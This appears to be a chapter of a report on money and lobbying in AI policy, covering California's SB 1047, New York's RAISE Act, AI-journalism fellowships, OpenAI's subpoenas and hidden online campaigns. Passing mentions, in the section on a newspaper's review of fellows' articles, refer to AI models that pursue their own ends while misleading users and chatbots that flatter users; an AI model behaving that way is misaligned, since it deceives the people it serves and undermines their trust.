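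The drafts of the Code required companies to assess the risk of losing human oversight, while assessing discrimination became optional. Raji's camp had long feared that talk of catastrophe would lead to this ranking, and the safety groups had lobbied throughout. But the only published lobbying papers on the change came from Google and Microsoft.

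## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 a16z and groups with ties to Open Philanthropy fought openly over SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February. Both sides argued in public letters, and the legislature posted each version of the bill online, so anyone can check the campaigners' claims against the text.

### What the bill required

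The final version of SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in President Biden's executive order. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers of these models to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, publish a safety plan and test whether the models could cause a "critical harm." This meant mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or comparably serious harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have counted as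 a developer only if the extra training was very large and cost more than $10 million.

Outside groups can formally sponsor a bill in California, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing center for researchers who could not afford private ones. Its proposal was added to the bill alongside the safety rules, according to Astral Codex Ten, a subscriber-funded blog whose author supported the bill and used anonymous allies as sources.

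The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Wiener then narrowed it in June with amendments that made the $100 million cost a condition of coverage. The amendments also required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was not dangerous, instead of requiring them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it was. Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists bigger concessions in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the planned state regulator, removed the threat of perjury charges, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger, and lowered the standard again to "reasonable care."

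The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security," because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### The campaign against the bill

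A16z made its opposition to the bill public in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview on the firm's podcast, a16z partner Anjney Midha urged Californians to phone their Assembly members and post on Twitter. He thought the safety concerns were "largely science fiction." He wanted no liability for the makers of models and more enforcement against people who misused them. Within days, a16z argued in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups, organised another letter, signed by more than 130 founders.

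On 1 July, Wiener (2024) published *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, in which he complained about the two firms' letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He wrote that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had first asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023. Y Combinator let him speak to its founders that July, and he told them he might drop the new regulator, according to *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* in The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that depends on donations.

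Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a long legal letter. It rightly objected that the bill then had no minimum cost for adapting an existing model, so the $100 million condition did not protect everyone Wiener said it did. He added the $10 million minimum two weeks later. Other points were weaker. The firm argued that start-ups would pass the $100 million mark because many had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on training one model. The firm also wrote that three models already exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to adapting a model the bill already covered, and these three had been trained from scratch.

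NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture capital, wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee four days later. The association objected to the words "reasonably exclude the possibility" and to fines based on the cost of developing a model, both of which Wiener had removed from the bill in June.

The large companies sent their own letters. Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta warned that developers would stop giving models away if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought in June that such a law was premature. After the August amendments, which met many of Anthropic's objections, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill.

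The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll whose question was printed by The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. It included a warning that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats." Even with that wording, only 46% opposed the bill, while 28% supported it. Politico's California newsletter reported the result before the Chamber had published the full poll. In supporters' own polls, between 59% and 77% favoured the bill. One of their questions described the safety tests and the liability for catastrophes but did not mention any costs to business. The most useful poll used wording that both sides had worked out together, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it found 62% for the bill and 25% against.

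On 15 August, the day Wiener made his largest concessions, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, organised the letter. Roll Call (2024), a newspaper that covers Congress, quoted the members' complaint that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as deepfakes. Deborah Raji's camp had made a similar argument for more than a year, but these members used it against a bill that Google and Meta also opposed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill on 16 August.

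By the end of August, opponents had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. Fast Company, a business magazine, reported that a16z had hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to press for a veto. Kinney was close to Newsom, who broke the state's Covid rules at Kinney's birthday dinner in 2020. Y Combinator also hired its first lobbyist in California, who had ties to Newsom.

More than 150 companies, groups and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. That count measures how well each side organised and is a poor guide to public opinion, since the jointly worded poll found more support than opposition.

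### Whether developers could go to jail

The claim most likely to frighten a founder, that the bill could put people in prison, had some basis. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 required the developer of a covered model to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury," that it was complying. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. A developer who thought a model too weak to need the full precautions had to certify the reasons in the same way. Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by up to four years in prison.

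But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener made this point in his July letter and gave the example of lying on a driver's licence application. The June text also protected developers who wrongly but honestly thought a model was exempt, if they reported the mistake in time and stopped running the model. The text did not criminalise building a model that somebody else misused.

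The opponents' statements varied a good deal in accuracy, even within a single interview.

| Speaker and date | Wording | Compared with the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A16z's introduction to the Midha interview, 19 June | Misrepresenting a model "could land a developer in jail for perjury" | Right, if the developer lied |
| Midha, in the interview | Criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" | Wrong |
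| Y Combinator's letter, by 1 July | Developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" | Wrong |
| Andreessen Horowitz's reply, 2 August | Officers could face charges for omitting "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" | Very unlikely without proof that the officer knew the statement was false |
| NVCA's letter, 6 August | "Potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" | Right for a lie, but the letter lists it as a penalty for failing to certify |

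In its August letter, a16z made a stronger argument. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that officers would have to swear to estimates, such as the chance that their precautions would fail. It predicted that lawyers would therefore tell officers to list every danger they could think of, which would make the reports useless. This is reasonable, because something similar has happened with company filings to financial regulators. The complaint was much milder than Midha's earlier one, when he told founders that nobody rational would "risk jail time" to improve AI.

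Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August. Brookings (2024), a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, observed that potential misrepresentations of the bill had influenced its final amendments. The Markup had explained where the jail claim came from and that jail was a risk only for those who lied. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a Fortune article, Goldman (2024) mentioned the penalty of perjury and quoted a founder who objected to it, but did not explain that only a deliberate lie would count as perjury.

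Midha also told listeners that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for the dangers in the bill. This was false when he said it, because the text at the time defined reasonable assurance as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty." The California Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* still describes the bill as an attempt to make developers "guarantee" that their models would never cause certain harms, although the final standard was reasonable care.

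Supporters made mistakes too. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused the members of Congress of joining in the lies by writing that the bill made companies follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. The newsletter quoted one of the bill's sponsors, who denied that the bill required this. But the June text did order developers to "implement all covered guidance," including NIST's, and later versions dropped that order. The members may have been working from an old draft, as the venture capital association was.

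### The interests reporters found among the opponents

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the godmother of AI, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. Lovely pointed out that the article did not disclose a16z's investment in her new $1 billion company. When the article appeared, the bill's shutdown rule covered only models that the developer still controlled, though the wording before June had been loose enough to support her worry.

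Li's article had considerable influence. Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its letter. Lovely describes a16z as the source of the misleading claims that Li and others repeated. The citations show that each opponent relied on the previous ones, but not that a16z's money led Li to write the article. She could have held the same view without the investment, as many academics who work with open models did. Readers should still have known about the investment, because both Li and her investor would benefit if the bill failed.

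Reuters had reported the investment in May 2024, but neither Goldman nor The Markup mentioned it when they named Li among the bill's critics. Newsletters and blogs linked the investment to her campaigning.

The American Prospect published most of the detail about the politicians. It reported that Lofgren and two other members of Congress from Silicon Valley, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and software companies in groups that opposed the bill. That was nearly half of the money from their 20 largest sources of donations. Google's share was almost $1 million. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

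These figures include gifts from employees, who may disagree with their employer. They also cover several decades, most of them before anyone had proposed an AI bill. Any politician from Silicon Valley would have a similar list. The daughter's job is a closer tie, although one state law would hardly affect the income of a lawyer at a company as large as Google. The article showed that the members had reason to listen to Google. It also asserted that their letter echoed industry lobbyists, but gave no matching passages.

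Pelosi and her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her disclosure for 2023. Her husband bought another $2.4 million of Nvidia shares that summer. Google would have had to comply with the bill, but Nvidia sells chips to all the developers and would have lost money only if they trained fewer large models. Astral Codex Ten passed on another theory from unnamed insiders, that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener because he might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. This theory and the one about her investments are both guesses about her motive. She also represented San Francisco, where many people work in AI.

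Kinney's hiring was the only one of these interests that a mainstream business magazine revealed in covering the bill. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist with a subscription newsletter, wrote the Prospect article and helped write *Lies and deception*. He was therefore responsible for much of the scrutiny of the bill's opponents, as Bordelon had been for much of the scrutiny of foundations in Washington.

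### Who paid for the sponsors

Goldman reported in Fortune that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. The foundation's public grants went to the center itself, but the bill's sponsor was the center's Action Fund, a social welfare organization with unnamed donors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the lobbying money came from Open Philanthropy.

Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes helped start. Hughes, like Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook, but he is better known for supporting guaranteed incomes and strict antitrust enforcement than for worrying about extinction. His background makes it harder to describe the bill as purely an effective altruist project. Neither Goldman nor The Markup named any donors to Encode Justice, though both quoted one of its leaders.

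The most serious conflict of interest among the bill's supporters involved Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped write the bill. In July 2024 Pirate Wires, a technology site whose founder worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund, reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety flaws. SB 1047 would have required tests and outside audits, so he might have profited from rules he helped draft, like the bootlegger in Bruce Yandle's theory. That gain would have been more direct than any that has been shown for Open Philanthropy.

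Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and continuing to advise Gray Swan without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists to show that their motives were as pure. Astral Codex Ten, which values the equity he gave away at about $20 million, blames "trolls" for using it to discredit him. His critics were right to raise his stake, whatever their motive, because legislators should know whether the person who wrote a testing rule owns part of a testing company. Giving up the shares also removed the problem, as Bero and Grundy's work on medical conflicts would recommend. There is no sign that Li or a16z's partners took up his challenge.

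He was also tied to the industry as a safety adviser to Musk's xAI. Musk endorsed the bill a few days after the two men discussed it. The Prospect reported this without suggesting that xAI would benefit. The only apparent benefit would be the burden of new duties on xAI's competitors, and xAI would have the same duties.

### What the lobbying filings leave out

None of these stories gives a figure from California's lobbying filings for either side. The filings could not have shown how much either side spent on SB 1047, because employers of lobbyists, as in Washington, report one total each quarter and need not divide it between bills.

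Lobbying spending from the following year gives a rough idea of scale. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit site, found that the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby California's legislature in the first half of 2025. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, another trade group, spent $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a new group backed by a16z and Y Combinator, spent $40,000. All four were lobbying on many bills, which no longer included SB 1047.

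Even these totals are small for firms with billions of dollars to invest. Much of the work against SB 1047 also took inexpensive forms, such as a podcast, an open letter and an article by a famous professor. Contacts in the governor's office may have mattered more than a large lobbying budget.

### The six questions applied to a story on each side

Goldman's July article is a news report on the whole dispute that names some of the supporters' funders. The Prospect, an opinion magazine, published its attack on the opponents at the end of August. The two articles are less well matched than Bordelon's two stories on fellows, so differences in tone count for less. The answers are again our own reading.

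| Question | Goldman on the supporters | The American Prospect on the opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and sum | Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn; no sums | Google and others; $4.2 million to three members of Congress |
| Payer's gain | None given | A16z's and Y Combinator's stakes in OpenAI; Pelosi's shares |
| Effect or connection | Connection | Connection; claims an echo of lobbyists without showing it |
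| Who passes judgment | Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator: "EA just doing EA things" | Wiener, one of the sponsors, an unnamed strategist, unnamed AI researchers |
| Reply | Long from Wiener; Hendrycks did not respond, so Goldman used his remarks to Bloomberg | The Chamber on its poll; nothing from Lofgren, Pelosi or a16z about money |
| Belief or symptom | Mostly belief | Mostly symptom of profit |

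Neither article told readers about the money on both sides. Goldman called effective altruism "controversial" and linked the Center for AI Safety to it, but described a16z only as a venture capital firm. a16z had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, according to its own August letter. The Prospect detailed the opponents' interests but did not mention that Open Philanthropy funded the center, whose director and lobbying arm both appear in the article.

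The forum readers who complained about Bordelon could therefore cite Goldman as another example of uneven disclosure, but they could not accuse her of hostility, since she gave Wiener and his allies plenty of room to explain the bill. The Prospect was much harsher on the bill's opponents than Goldman was on its supporters. It printed no response from Lofgren about her daughter or from Pelosi about her shares, and both deserved a chance to respond.

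Martin Casado, a partner at a16z and one of the bill's loudest critics, made the missing disclosure himself at a conference in December 2024, after Newsom had vetoed the bill. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, according to Fortune (2024).

### Whether the campaign caused the veto

The campaign's clearest effect was on the bill's text. Calvin, writing for a sponsor of the bill, said the August amendments answered concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. Several of the amendments match what a16z had asked for, but a16z cannot take sole credit because Anthropic had also wanted the proposed new regulator removed.

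It is harder to show that lobbying produced the veto. Newsom had warned legislators in May against chasing "a shiny object" and overregulating, before Midha's interview and long before Fast Company reported on Kinney. He had other reasons to please the industry. Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten. But Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and any governor would worry about losing them.

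Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill covered too few models, matched neither side's lobbying. Opponents had feared that the bill would spread to small models, and supporters had promised that it wouldn't. Newsom may have wanted a reason that did not make him seem careless about safety, or he may have meant it as an argument for regulating uses of AI, which a16z had requested. Marc Andreessen publicly thanked him for "siding with California Dynamism."

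On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on AI, listing Li first. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage risks. The law creates no new liability for harm, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), an article by Skadden, a law firm that advises companies. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied for safety rules, had hoped for a larger result, arguing in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that SB 1047 would have pushed Congress to act.

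### New York's RAISE Act

The same investors faced a similar bill in New York the next year. The RAISE Act would have required developers of advanced AI to write plans to keep their systems from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Legislators from both parties passed it in June 2025 and left the decision to Governor Kathy Hochul. A16z and Y Combinator backed a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Eight months earlier, Casado had said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

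Bloomberg Law mentioned the investors in its headline and, by the second paragraph, had named the two firms and explained what they wanted from Hochul. In July 2024, Goldman had reported the investors' arguments more fully than their interests. The coverage probably changed partly because SB 1047 had made a16z's opposition to state AI laws familiar.

The firms lobbied Hochul to veto the act, but she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's new law. By then its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future, the super PAC network partly funded by a16z's founders, had named him as its first target.

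## Who paid for journalism and online campaigns

Donors worried about AI paid the salaries of some reporters who covered these fights, and many of those reporters' employers took money from AI companies. Both sides also paid for online messages, and readers didn't always learn who was paying.

### The Tarbell fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains reporters and pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows now take a three-month remote course, attend a week-long summit and then report on AI for nine months at an outlet such as Time or CBS News. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000. Tarbell interviews candidates first, and then the newsrooms do. The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

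As with the congressional fellowships, an outside body pays and the host directs the work. The newsroom also gets a reporter for free, which matters in an industry short of money. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs.

Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Manifund is a grants platform with roots in effective altruism. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of the total and Jaan Tallinn another 8%. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1%.

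Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, arranged a much smaller donation of $10,000 to Tarbell in 2025. Several Tarbell fellows had approached him for their articles, and he wrote that they asked better and often more critical questions than their senior colleagues. He may well be right, but he was helping to fund people who interview him. Tarbell returned the money in September 2026 because Manifund, which had passed it on, had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive at one of Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

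Crosson says two firewalls protect the journalism, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI and edited by a journalist.

A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but it does not affect which subjects get a reporter, and the Tarbell Center has clear preferences about that. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, it said it wanted journalists to treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change. It listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks among the reasons newsrooms would otherwise fail to cover the subject properly. It also argued for investigations of corporate lobbying, giving SB 1047 and Leading the Future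 as examples, but did not mention investigating foundations. Donors who fund concern about AI risk are therefore paying for scrutiny of those who fund its dismissal, which Tarbell openly describes as a benefit.

The sums are growing. In October 2026, Tarbell pledged $10 million for newsrooms by the end of 2027, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Another $250,000 went to an NPR desk that covers power and influence, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

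### OpenAI's subpoenas and the NBC story

The fellowships became controversial because of a story about OpenAI. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth group Encode, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin had worked on SB 1047, which Encode had helped sponsor. Encode had three full-time employees and was working on SB 53, the narrower safety law that Governor Newsom signed that September.

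The subpoena came out of litigation between OpenAI and Elon Musk over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that the subpoena demanded, among other things, Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

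Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He argued that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and had sided with Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. OpenAI was in effect investigating Encode's funding itself, using legal powers that reporters don't have.

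Kwon's question about money was reasonable, because it would be important news if a rival were secretly paying for criticism of OpenAI. But Calvin's messages about a state bill go well beyond the question of who funds his employer, and OpenAI was trying to change that bill at the time. The company had asked Newsom's office to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's Code of Practice. Johnston said he would gladly have answered the question about Musk with "man I wish." Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk does not fund it, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the company should not become "a frightening power."

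NBC News reported in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, as Futurism recounted. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor in December, revealed that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected that a Tarbell fellow wrote the story and that Tarbell took money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

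OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The institute's gift dates from 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, so NBC could have known about it before publishing. Readers also could not have guessed the link, because the money passed through an intermediary.

OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting but did not dispute what it said. The San Francisco Standard had already written about Calvin's subpoena in September, and Goldman had reported on Johnston's. The facts were true and newsworthy regardless of who paid the NBC reporter. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson thought it "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

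Tani's own view was more mixed. He wrote that Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but that editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by an outside group with an ideological position. Semafor itself had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked a leading specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media for an opinion, but the specialist had ties to one of the organisations and declined.

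### The Washington Examiner's review of fellows' articles

While Tani was making inquiries, the Washington Examiner published a critical article about Tarbell, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics.

The article gives no count and no comparison with other reporters, so the finding means very little. In 2025, safety and regulation were among the most common topics for anyone covering AI. The examples also fit the headline badly. They include deepfakes, cheating, biased models, data centres' electricity use and chatbots that may encourage eating disorders. Most of these are the present harms that Deborah Raji's camp accuses effective altruists of neglecting. Only one example, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close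 to effective altruists' central fear.

The review did find some positive stories. The fellow at the South China Morning Post wrote about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study of chatbots that flatter their users. The Examiner took the second article as a sign that even fellows who wrote good news soon went back to bad news. An ordinary reporter covering AI could just as easily have written two such articles in a week.

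The article's claim about the volume of coverage is better supported. Sixteen extra reporters produce stories that would not otherwise exist, and donors decide that these reporters will cover AI rather than, say, housing. Its September 2026 follow-up, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the accusation more specific by linking the donors to a company.

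A fair test would compare the fellows with colleagues who covered AI for the same newsrooms in the same months. If, for example, 30% of the fellows' articles and 28% of their colleagues' were about safety or regulation, the donors' money probably changed little except the number of articles. If the colleagues' share was 10%, that would suggest the money mattered, although Tarbell might have picked people who already cared about the subject. To separate those explanations, a researcher could look at what the fellows wrote before they joined, and at finalists whom Tarbell interviewed and turned down. The people who sort the articles should not know who wrote them.

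Besides comparing topics, a good study would count how often each group investigated Anthropic or Coefficient Giving, since a donor may benefit more from the stories that nobody writes. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit that gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI, could supply another comparison. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives." If Tarbell's fellows and the Pulitzer Center's wrote about much the same things, their funders' opinions would seem to matter less than the news.

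### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay news organisations far more than Tarbell does, mostly through licensing deals. These deals let a company such as OpenAI use a publisher's articles in answers to users' questions or to train models. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, signed one in December 2023, and Time followed in 2024. News Corp made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. That is nearly ten times what Tarbell has raised in total.

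OpenAI also gives newsrooms money outright. It has become the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash over a few years, according to Tofel (2026) in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and has consulted for two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money. One is the Lenfest Institute, which helps local newspapers use AI. OpenAI and Microsoft each contributed $5 million to launch its fellowship programme in 2024, half of it in software credits, according to the institute. OpenAI alone added another $10 million in September 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*.

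OpenAI's $25 million is close to the $26 million that Tarbell has received, but Lenfest's programme pays for newsrooms to build things with AI, such as tools for finding subscribers, whereas Tarbell pays for articles about AI. Tarbell's donors therefore have a more direct way to influence what readers see. Any influence OpenAI has depends on an editor hesitating to annoy a company that supports the newspaper.

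Tofel thinks such pressure is real but editors can resist it. He regards OpenAI's gifts as marketing that may also "blunt any impulses toward regulation," and he recalls that Facebook once funded news generously and then cut off the flow of news to its users. He advises telling readers about the original donor as well as any intermediary, which would have spared NBC its embarrassment.

Some owners of news outlets have a financial interest in AI. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post, and Amazon, which he founded, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Marc Benioff, who owns Time, has a similar interest.

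Publishers can also have a financial reason to be hostile to AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told a conference in 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*. A critic could attribute a harsh Times story about OpenAI to the lawsuit as easily as others attribute a gentle story elsewhere to a licensing deal.

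There is hardly any evidence that the deals with OpenAI affected coverage. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, signed its deal ten days after Bordelon's story on the fellows whom OpenAI and other companies helped to fund. Five months later Politico ran his article on the industry's lobbying campaign, so it evidently remained interested in technology companies. But that article was mainly about IBM, Meta and their allies, so it isn't evidence of whether Politico would have pursued OpenAI as hard. The Wall Street Journal is a better example, because it revealed the launch of Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, more than a year after its owner, News Corp, signed with OpenAI.

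Two published stories are weak evidence of what editors dropped or never assigned. Researchers could compare each outlet's coverage of OpenAI before and after it signed a deal with the company, and compare any change with that at outlets that signed no deal over the same period. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Campaigns that hid their sponsors

Advertising and licensing deals involve a known company, but the funder is harder to identify when a message appears to come from an independent person or group. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, has paid influencers to promote its views. A news site called Acutus and an online account under the name "Jonathan Doomer" have also been accused of hidden campaigning, though these two cases are less informative than one in which the payer is known.

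In 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had paid for a California coalition on child safety and AI, and that some of the groups that supported it had not known this. The coalition backed rules that OpenAI had negotiated, so it was not simply fighting regulation. A company may prefer a law it helped write to one it did not. The groups were still entitled to know who was paying, and only months earlier OpenAI had complained to NBC about a much less direct link.

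Johnston, the recipient of the OpenAI subpoena, has done much of the reporting on hidden campaigns, writing for the newsletter Model Republic. In January 2026 he described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and said the similarities hinted at a coordinated effort (Johnston 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*). As with the identical requests from Google and Microsoft in Brussels, the wording suggests a shared text but doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone was paid. Nvidia would have gained most obviously from the bill's defeat, which is a reason to look into its role but not evidence that it was involved.

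His largest project followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, set out to discover whether the attacks on AI safety groups that followed were honest scepticism or an organised campaign. He worked in four steps:

1. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X.
2. He identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks.
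3. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a group that tests AI models.
4. He plotted each line of attack by day, and looked up the accounts' ties to the industry and the White House.

Every line of attack rose sharply right after the resignation. Johnston concluded that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had generated and amplified much of the backlash. The network included a16z, Leading the Future, the All-In podcast and Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that does not name its donors. He wrote that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

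The study makes a good case that people with money at stake were among the loudest critics. It can't show how much of the backlash they caused, because Johnston studied accounts he had chosen because they promoted the attacks. If 40 accounts with industry ties posted constantly while 40,000 unconnected people said the same thing once each, his charts would show only the 40 accounts.

The timing is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024. An audience that large would have produced many angry replies even without an organiser. Posting the same argument in the same week doesn't prove coordination either, since partisans on every issue repeat one another. To distinguish a coordinated campaign from a spontaneous reaction, Johnston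 would need evidence of payments, instructions or shared drafts, or a comparable analysis of how accounts tied to safety groups had spread Coxon's thread.

Johnston acknowledges several of these problems, including that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk and deserve scepticism too. Some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties, among them the right-wing health commentator Mike Adams, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Johnston also has a personal stake, as a campaigner whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

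### Undisclosed money on the side of concern

Campaigners for AI safety did much of the investigating into their opponents' hidden campaigns, so they were unlikely to find many on their own side. Other people have looked for hidden campaigns on the safety side and found less than they suspected.

The clearest failure of disclosure came in November 2026 at The New York Times, which had just hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI. In the first half of the year she had received $50,000 as a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, according to *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 of a report on the financial site ZeroHedge. The network had bought Anthropic shares for $1.5 million from the bankrupt FTX in March 2024, and they were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. On the day Anthropic set the price of its shares,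 the Times published Sun's article on what the company's employees believe about safety, with no mention of the residency.

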